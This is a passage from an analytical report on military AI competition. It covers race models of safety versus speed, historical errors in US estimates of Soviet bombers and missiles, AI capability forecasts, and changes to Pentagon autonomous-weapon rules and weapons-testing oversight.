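- If it is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe, and there is no risk either way.

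If the weaker, better-understood version carries a 1% risk of disaster, "very low" means 0.02 or less. The proof also requires this risk to be small, the most powerful version's risk to be intermediate, and learning to be either slow enough or fast enough. Stafford and colleagues considered only the least dangerous pattern of behaviour when the states could settle into several, so real rivals could behave more dangerously.

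In this model, the most worrying rival is one that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning if it gambles. A state that is hopelessly behind does not gamble. Helping a trailing state catch up could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, and Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results as a general reason to widen or narrow gaps. They prefer reducing enmity, because more enmity never makes the race safer.

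They mostly studied disasters that hurt both sides. Their numerical examples gave the same main results when the harm fell only on the state that deployed the technology, as L does in the invented game. The one difference is that if a rival's disaster would hurt everyone, a leader has a reason to rush to end the race before the rival causes one.

### Safety spent on speed

In the earlier invented game with L at 500, both states test and each has a 2% accident risk. If engineers invent a guard that lowers the accident risk of a hastily tested drone from 10% to 6% but leaves a fully tested one at 2%, cutting tests adds only 4 percentage points of risk. A state then does better by cutting tests as long as L is below 750, so both states cut them. Each state's accident risk triples, from 2% to 6%, and its average result falls from 40 points to 20.

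With L at 200, both states were already cutting before the same guard was added, so it lowers their accident risk from 10% to 6%. A much better guard, such as one that lowered the risk of a hasty drone to 1%, would reduce accidents in either case, even though both states would cut.

Economists call this risk compensation, and it also appears in the model of Stafford and colleagues. In one of their examples, if the most powerful version of a technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold off at first and later use a safer version. If the chance is below about 17%, they use the most powerful version at every stage. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

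Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model, by Trager, Bova and others, of the trade-off between safety and performance. In this model, competitors may respond to a safety breakthrough by building more powerful and riskier systems until they have cancelled out the safety gain. They can't do this if they have already pushed performance as far as is practical. Safety research is therefore most useful when competitors are careless, since careful ones have more room to increase performance.

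Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would raise total risk. In this model, that could happen only if the improvement worked at every level of performance and a particular rule decided the winner. Competitors are more likely to trade part of the safety gain for speed. The X-62A's safety system made testing faster as well as safer, which seems a sensible use of it. The danger comes when an office treats such a system as a reason to fly fewer tests, especially if the system can fail together with the controller.

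### Races that continue

States usually watch each other and adjust their choices over time. Han and co-authors have studied this with evolutionary models, in which players copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best one. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe development is slower and costs more, and the risk falls on the player who skips precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version in which an unsafe player may also be found out, and then earns nothing because nobody will adopt its product. A military buyer could impose that penalty on a contractor if it discovered that the contractor had been careless.

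Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play such a race in pairs, each person acting as a company. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who got furthest won 100 points. Unsafe moves increased a winner's risk of losing everything. A winner who had made only unsafe moves faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

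The researchers had predicted fewer unsafe moves in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. One reason may be that both groups had a strong incentive to make a few unsafe moves. In a nine-round game, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, he wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it even in the 90% group. On average he gets about 99 points.

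The rival's last move did predict what a player would do next. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence that falling behind made players less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect applied when both players had just played safe, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against treating either as causal. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much rivalry adds to risk-taking.

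Players that respond to each other may also be able to restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model has two main patterns of behaviour. Either both firms always race, or they follow what the paper calls pacing, in which the leader pauses when it is too far ahead of safety knowledge and lets that knowledge or the other firm catch up.

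When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. When the risk is high, only pacing, or lasting joint restraint, is stable. In between, either can persist, so the outcome may depend on what the firms expect of each other. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, a more hopeful result than risk compensation, but never rules out racing completely.

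Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, secrecy usually made bitter rivals safer. The results differ because players in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the race continues, so players can reward restraint and respond to a breach, but only if they can see what the other side is doing. Military competition lasts for decades, so the model of a continuing race seems the better guide, which makes inspection between states more valuable.

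Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. The results fit a disaster such as an accidental war better than an ordinary weapons accident. A drone that kills bystanders does not end the rival's programme, so most autonomous weapons probably belong in the low-risk case, where the model gives little reason to expect restraint without an agreement.

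*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. As with L, each state pauses if losing control would be bad enough, but the threshold can depend on what the rival does. In the paper's "trust" case, a state does best by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. Two states could then both prefer to pause and still race because neither is sure the other will pause. The invented game has no such case, because cutting adds the same 30 points whatever the rival does.

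Two other models from 2026 are about firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more competitors shifts effort from safety to speed, and that beyond a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also slow deployment, because a firm may wait for its rivals to experiment first. An army might likewise wait for others to discover the faults in a new kind of drone.

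### Is it an arms race?

All these models assume a race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre argues that military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more comparable rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast in response to each other. Spending normally grows 4% to 5% a year, but in an arms race growth exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a standard example. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

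That figure is now six years old, so applying Wallace's test today would require newer data. Scharre also says AI spending is hard to count because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. His more lasting point is that states can believe they are in a race whether or not they meet the definition. States that believe this may field systems before testing them fully, which he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. He wants officials to stop talking about an AI arms race because it may encourage other states to take shortcuts.

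The models support him on this, since each side acts on what it believes about the prize, the rival and the risk. In the invented game, suppose L is 500 and the prize is worth 100, but both governments come to believe it is worth 200. Both then cut safety, and each gets 0 on average instead of 40.

His main example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow that can form around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline" had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. This is much better evidence of haste than most accident investigations provide, but the manager blamed a budget deadline rather than a foreign rival.

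One reply to the fear of a race to the bottom is that unreliable weapons hurt their owners. Scharre accepts much of this and says that armed forces want systems they can trust and control. In the invented game, unreliability raises L because the owner's troops may die when a drone fails. It also makes cutting less useful for winning, since a drone that breaks down in battle brings little advantage. If a state that cut against a careful rival won only 55% of the time, testing would be the better choice whenever L was above 62.5, so both states would test even with L at 200.

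This reply is strongest for failures that the owner notices and suffers from, such as a drone that crashes or attacks its own side. It is weaker when the victims are other people. The United States lost much less when the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655 than the people aboard and their families did. Armed forces also accept many accidents among their own people. Scharre reports that accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Stafford and colleagues mention more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the military was rapidly adopting new kinds of aircraft. The military evidently kept up that haste despite a large L, perhaps because losing the war would have been far worse.

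### Unmeasured numbers and divided governments

Few of the numbers in these models come from measurement. The switch at L = 375 assumes that cutting tests adds 8 percentage points of accident risk. If it added 2 points, the switch would come at 1,500, and if it added 20, at 150. An adviser who knew only that the added risk was between 2 and 20 points could not tell a government with an L of 500 what to do. The 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing is their own estimate, based on surveys of experts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to calculate how much each incentive contributes to racing, but it is about AI laboratories, and its numbers would not apply to drones.

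The invented game also assumes that a state knows its accident risk before deciding whether to test. In practice, a state learns its risk by testing. It needs about 150 trials without an accident to support a claim that the risk is below 2%. If it stops after 30, it can claim only that the risk is probably below 10%. Its drone may be as safe as a fully tested one or much less safe, and officials who want to field it can choose to believe it is safe. Scharre warns that institutions under pressure may distort their own view of risk in this way. Some have cited such distortion as a cause of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

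Most of these models treat a competitor as a single actor with one set of gains and losses. But a defence ministry contains programme managers, testers, commanders and politicians, and each would lose something different in an accident. Suppose L is 500 for the country, but the official who sets the test schedule will have moved to another post before most accidents would happen. He therefore behaves as if L were 200. If he also gets full credit for fielding the drone first, he will cut the tests even though his country would do better if he finished them. The crews who flew the V-22 had far more to lose than its manager, but they did not set its schedule.

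## How well states have forecast their rivals' capabilities

Governments in a race act on their beliefs about their rival, which can be badly wrong. Historians can now get some idea of how large such mistakes can be by comparing declassified American estimates of Soviet weapons with what the Soviet Union actually had.

### Why estimates of a rival go wrong

States hide their weapons, so analysts often have to judge a whole force from a few glimpses. An analyst who has seen one new drone at a parade cannot tell whether the rival has five or 500.

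An analyst also has a reason to prefer the higher estimate, because overestimating a rival wastes money, while underestimating it may lose a war. Planning for the worst case can be sensible, but the worst case is not the most likely one, and overestimates compound when they are multiplied together. An analyst who doubles the number of factories, the shifts per factory and the output per shift ends up with eight times the original figure.

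Analysts who lack information about a rival may assume that it thinks and builds as their own side does, a habit known as mirror-imaging. In one declassified *National Intelligence Estimate* released by the State Department, American analysts acknowledged relying on "US analogy" to judge how accurate Soviet missiles were.

Estimates also affect budgets. An air force that reports a large enemy bomber fleet can make a stronger case for funding its own bombers. Even sincere analysts may therefore find the evidence for a large fleet more convincing than they should.

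A state that acts on a mistaken estimate of a rival can make the estimate partly true. Suppose a state buys armed drones to guard its border. Its neighbour cannot tell whether they are for defence or attack, so it buys drones too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one side's precaution looks like a threat to the other even if neither wants a war. According to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, the dilemma is most acute when attacking seems easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

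The paper argues that AI makes both conditions more likely. States may think that a weapon acting at machine speed gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. They also cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon uses AI, because that depends on its software, and even if they find out, the software may soon change. A state in this position may rush its own weapons into service without rigorous testing. Like Scharre, the paper recommends that governments stop talking about an AI arms race. It also recommends that they stop announcing decisive advantages, though a government has to look strong enough to deter an attack.

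### The bomber gap

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, edited by the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird, includes an internal CIA history and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how the United States misjudged Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s.

In July 1955, American officers at a Moscow air display counted 28 Bisons, a new type of Soviet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. US Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice that many. Some analysts later suspected that the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

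To predict how many Bisons the Soviets would have, Air Force analysts studied the Moscow factory that made them. They worked out its floor space from captured German photographs, then assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that the Soviets would soon open a second factory. They also believed the Soviet Union wanted enough bombers to destroy a long list of American targets, which by American calculations would take about 500. In 1956, the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could have 500 within four or five years.

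Economists at the CIA tested this prediction by reading the tail numbers in photographs of the aircraft. The Air Force thought the factory made Bisons in batches of ten. The economists found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that each batch contained five aircraft, so the Soviets were building only about half as many as the estimate assumed.

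The Air Force reasonably objected that the sample was too small, but such a sample does not have to be very large. If each batch had contained ten aircraft and the photographs had shown a random sample of them, about half the tail numbers should have ended in 5 to 9. The chance of seeing none of those in ten sightings is about one in 1,000.

The argument was still going on in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies then dropped their forecasts of a large bomber force. But according to Kaplan, they kept their belief about what the Soviets wanted, and Air Force intelligence simply applied the figure of 500 to missiles instead of bombers.

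### The missile gap

In November 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 nuclear-capable intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready for use by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States planned to have 65 of its Atlas ICBMs by 1961. The projected difference became known as the missile gap.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear. In February 1959, he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented this as fact.

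The CIA history compares later estimates with the number of launchers that analysts eventually concluded the Soviets had:

| Date | Joint estimate, early 1960 | Air Force estimate, early 1960 | Joint estimate, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

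The June 1961 estimate for mid-1961 was at least 12 times too high, even though it involved almost no forecasting, since it described the force the Soviets had that month.

The biggest mistake was to treat tests as evidence of deployment. The Soviets had flown an ICBM, the SS-6, before the Americans successfully flew theirs, and they kept testing it, so analysts expected them to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was cumbersome because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed huge support facilities. The Soviets put it at only one operational location and worked on better missiles instead.

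An expert panel expected the Soviets to complete 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but they had completed only 25 by August. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than rushed, and the agencies lowered their forecasts. In early 1960, a working group examined about 95 possible launch sites, many of them on an Air Force list, and could confirm only the main test range.

The Air Force argued that American spying had missed the others. The CIA's analysts answered partly by comparing the Soviets with Americans. They asked US contractors what a large missile programme required, and estimated that the Soviets would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. This comparison helped because it concerned practical needs, such as labour and concrete, rather than intentions.

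Competition for budgets explains some of the disagreement between the estimates, but it explains less of the error they shared. The Air Force, which wanted more American bombers and missiles, usually had the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had the lowest. Yet the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the joint range, and even the Army and Navy generally guessed too high. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was also badly wrong.

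Better photographs settled the matter. President Eisenhower had stopped U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly because of Soviet complaints, and they ended for good after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Over the next year, satellite photographs showed that many suspected missile sites were something else or were barely under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

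In September 1961, the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate, to between 10 and 25 launchers (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961, released by the State Department).

By then, the United States had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for striking the Soviet Union, partly because of the false estimates and partly because of real Soviet achievements, such as Sputnik and the first Soviet ICBM test. The United States had deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959, and Bird and Bird think it was ahead by 1961 and probably from 1959 onwards. The number of Soviet launchers then rose from four to 91 in two years. This increase fits the security dilemma but is weak evidence for it, because the Soviets were already developing new missiles and Penkovsky had warned that they would eventually have many.

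### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts also seriously underestimated Soviet capabilities. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA memorandum still gave the same dates.

Even the CIA's worst-case date was almost a year too late, so planning for it would not have helped. A wider range of dates would have served planners better, because it would have shown how little the analysts knew.

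Analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a working atomic bomb later than it did in 1949, but in the missile gap they overestimated how many working missiles Soviet forces would have. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but recent forecasts of AI and military drones show a similar difference between predicting when a technology will first work and predicting how many weapons a rival will have.

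### Replicator's pledge

In August 2023, the US deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, launched Replicator, a programme to buy large numbers of cheap autonomous drones and boats to keep pace with China. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), the aim was to field "multiple thousands" by August 2025.

In December 2024, an official at the Pentagon unit running the Replicator programme said it was in good shape to deliver thousands of cheap drones within eight months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. When the deadline came, current and former officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Congressional Research Service also put the number in the hundreds and found unsolved technical problems.

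The exact number of drones Replicator has delivered is secret. According to the Washington Times (2025), supporters judge the programme mainly by whether it changed how the Pentagon buys weapons, and they call it a success on that measure. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports the former director's claim that his team had delivered hundreds and that the goal had been on track when he left a few months earlier.

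A Chinese analyst who took the pledge literally would have expected at least 2,000 systems when there were fewer than 1,000, overestimating the force by at least a factor of two and perhaps by ten. The analyst could not easily have corrected the mistake, because the United States did not publish the number. A rival who hears only the announcement may find it hard to tell a real target, like the Pentagon's, from a bluff, like Khrushchev's.

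Replicator is an imperfect test of how well states forecast their rivals' capabilities, because the forecasters were predicting the progress of their own programme. But even though they knew its contracts, suppliers and problems, they were wrong about what would happen in eight months. Analysts looking at another country's secret programme will usually know much less.

Other predictions are too vague to score. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts and officials hardly disputed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons "within the next few years". Senior officials have still not confirmed whether the country has developed any, so the public cannot tell if the prediction was right. China's forces are at least as hard for outsiders to count, although Chinese military writers' complaints about their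 own side offer some clues.

### What AI can do and what armies have

A laboratory result does not show what an army can do, though people often treat it as if it did. A laboratory might have an AI model that can plan an attack by 100 drones, while the country's army has only 12 drones, no spare batteries and one officer who knows how to use the software.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's laboratory results. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict several kinds of technical progress. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given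 AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

A good forecaster sometimes gives a low probability to an event that then happens. All four measures also reflected the same rapid progress in language models, so the four forecasting errors were not independent. But the results surprised the forecasters in the same direction each time.

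More recent forecasts have been better. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. The typical respondent was young, worked or studied in AI and expected rapid progress.

| What people forecast for the end of 2025 | Middle forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
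| Score on cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some forecasters underestimated AI models' cybersecurity scores because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones, which might draw attention to what the models could do in an attack. Foreign intelligence analysts have the same difficulty, since a low published score may mean that a model is weak or that its owner is withholding a higher score.

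METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so an analyst relying on a year-old measurement would badly underestimate current models.

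Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, one model had already reached about 12 hours, though the true value could have been anything from five to 66 hours. In March, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure was 27 hours, much closer to her first forecast, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is only approximate.

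These measurements cover only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the companies that build the models see such a difference, an army has little reason to expect models to perform as well in the field as they do on benchmarks.

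An army also needs much more than a good model. Suppose a new drone unit needs enough aircraft, reliable radios, trained crews and approved software, each with a 70% chance of being ready on time. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four will be ready on time is only 24%. An analyst who considers only the software will expect the unit far too early. In 2023 the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, many still in testing, according to Bajak. A former Pentagon AI official said the department was struggling to adopt even the previous generation of machine learning.

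Forecasters seem to overestimate how quickly people will build and install new equipment. The missile estimates and Replicator both fit this pattern, as do two results from the 2022 tournament that are unrelated to weapons. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

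AI companies' revenue is a counterexample, because it grew almost twice as fast as forecasters expected. But customers can start using AI software as soon as they pay for it, without waiting for a factory to build it. Military decision-support software may spread in the same way, so analysts who rely on a rule of thumb based on missiles and drones could notice it too late. A state that already owned 10,000 drones with replaceable software could also suddenly turn a laboratory advance into a military one, through an update that satellite photographs would not show.

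### From forecast to test

A weapon that will enter service in 2030 has to work against the capabilities the enemy has then, so testers need to forecast those capabilities before they can decide what to test. Suppose a navy is developing a gun to protect ships from drones, and the gun can shoot down 40 before it needs reloading. If the navy expects attacks by 30 drones, it will test the gun against 30, and it may pass easily. If the enemy then sends 100, at least 60 will get through. If the navy expects 100 but the enemy has only 30, the gun will fail a test it didn't need to pass, and ships may spend another year without it.

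An overestimate therefore makes the test harder, because the gun must deal with a stronger enemy, and makes the deadline seem closer, because that enemy appears to be coming soon. An office that accepts both conclusions has to do more testing in less time. If it can't, it may keep the deadline and drop the harder trials, leaving the weapon untested against the threat that justified the hurry.

Testers also need more trials when they are unsure what the enemy has. If the enemy may have any of three kinds of jammer, testers who want to show that a drone fails less than 1% of the time against each need 300 trials without a failure per jammer, or 900 in all. If they can run only 300 and divide them equally, they can show only that the failure rate is below about 3% against each jammer. Good intelligence that ruled out two of the jammers would reduce the number of trials needed from 900 to 300.

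The evidence testers should use also depends on what they are forecasting. To decide how many drones to fly against the navy's gun, they should look at the rival's factories, stocks and crews, because laboratory results will probably suggest too many. They should give laboratory results more weight when deciding how skilfully to attack the gun's software, since a hacker may be able to use a new AI model within days. A team that relied on the typical 2025 forecast would have prepared for weaker AI hackers than the ones that arrived.

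Forecasts can change faster than test plans. Between June and September 1961, the estimate of the current Soviet ICBM force fell from 50–100 launchers to 10–25. A test schedule or deadline based on the June figure would have needed revising within three months.

### Why the famous cases may mislead

The bomber and missile gaps became famous because the estimates were so wrong. They are hardly separate cases, since many of the same people worked on both and carried assumptions from one to the other. The estimates are also all American, and Soviet analysts may have misjudged the United States more or less badly, or in other ways.

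Accurate estimates attract much less attention than mistaken ones. The September 1961 document that ended belief in the missile gap also covered Soviet medium-range missiles. The agencies wrote that the new information "strongly supports" their earlier estimate of those missiles, but few people remember this.

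## How the United States changed its testing rules and offices, 2012–2026

Many of the American files on autonomous weapons are already public, including the Pentagon's rules, an order from the defense secretary to move faster, and an audit of the office that oversees weapons tests. Outsiders can use them to follow what officials did about testing while worrying about rivals, without waiting decades as historians did for the files on the missile gap.

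### Which weapons need senior approval

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often take it to mean that a human must approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judgement it requires covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Suppose a captain knows that every ship in a bay is hostile, and she sends a drone to attack any ship it finds there in the next hour. She could satisfy the directive without approving any of the individual shots. The directive also doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate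 levels" has never had a clear definition.

For some weapons, the directive requires approval by three senior officials. The table applies the 2023 version to some imagined systems.

| Imagined system | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Required |
| A drone that can attack only the vehicle its operator has picked | Not required, because the drone is semi-autonomous |
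| Supervised guns that shoot down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Not required |
| Supervised guns that shoot down missiles attacking an uncrewed ship | Not required, though the 2012 version had no such exemption |
| A jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | Not required, because jamming is neither lethal nor physical force |
| Separate software that proposes targets for a person to approve | Outside the directive, because the software is not a weapon system |

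A weapon counts as semi-autonomous for this purpose only if it has no mode in which it is designed to choose its own targets, so a maker can't avoid the review by telling operators to leave the autonomous mode off.

Patriot probably falls under the exemption for local defence, since people supervise it while it protects bases from missiles. Its accidents in 2003 show that such a weapon can still be dangerous. Exempt weapons do not need the senior review, but they must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

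Officials review a weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the plans for testing it. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman check the test results. The first review comes while the design is still easy to change. Hawley complained that operators got to try Patriot only when it was nearly finished.

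Under the directive, engineers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not select new targets.

After every change, testers must also check that the safety features still work. This suits ordinary software updates, but it helps little with the AI agents that Richard and colleagues describe, because their memory can change their behaviour without an update.

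The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees, with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

The 2023 revision is evidence against the idea that competition steadily weakens safety rules. American officials were much more worried about China in 2023 than in 2012, yet they kept both reviews and added only a narrow exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

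### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while the office oversees them and reports the results to Congress. The office covers all kinds of weapons, most of which are not autonomous.

On May 27, 2025, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these numbers of authorised civilian posts:

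| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The office lost two-thirds of its posts in a month. It had regained a quarter of those lost posts by January, but its land warfare team had hardly recovered.

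Other accounts of the same audit give a higher number of posts before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, and an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) also gives 126. The table may leave out some administrative staff. If 126 is right, the office lost three-quarters of its posts.

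The office also began to oversee fewer weapons. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, counts only programmes whose operational testing the office oversees. That count fell from 251 to 152 on the day of the confirmation hearing for the office's new director. One of the programmes removed covered a pair of new infantry weapons.

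The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's finding that some programmes had finished testing and that the Pentagon had cancelled some and merged others. The office had also decided that some programmes no longer needed oversight. Staff cuts are most likely to have influenced that last group of decisions, because an office with a third of its former posts has a reason to decide that fewer programmes need oversight.

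The remaining staff still had more to do. The office had about one authorised post for every three programmes before the cuts, and about one for every six after them, when it had 30 posts for 173 programmes. By January it had one for every four, if the list of programmes had not changed.

Action officers, who follow individual weapons, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The officers had an interest in arguing for more staff, but GAO also found specific disruptions. A work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure rooms it used for classified work. Breaking Defense also reported gaps in expertise in fields such as electronic warfare, which matters for any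 drone that an enemy may try to jam.

The testing office also lost influence. The cuts eliminated senior civilians who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders in charge of weapon programmes, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. A junior analyst who finds a fault in a weapon may have more trouble than a senior one getting a general to delay the weapon.

Action officers also worried that the armed services might use the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing and fielding weapons, to avoid some tests. The law requires the office to oversee major programmes, which POGO describes as those above certain cost thresholds. A cheap drone may never reach the threshold, so the office would oversee its testing only if someone decided that it should. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of middle-tier programmes.

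GAO did find that the changes helped by streamlining some of the office's processes. Hegseth had expected them to save $300 million a year, remove duplicated work and get the best weapons to troops faster. The saving is small by the Pentagon's standards, at less than 0.03% of the $1.15 trillion authorised in the defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The argument about speed is more serious, because getting an important weapon to troops a month sooner could be worth far more than the office's salaries.

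Hegseth justified the cut mostly as a way to reduce bureaucracy. He also wanted faster fielding, but the published quotations from his order do not mention a rival about to overtake the United States. The cut is therefore strong evidence of reduced oversight but only weak evidence that international competition was the cause.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

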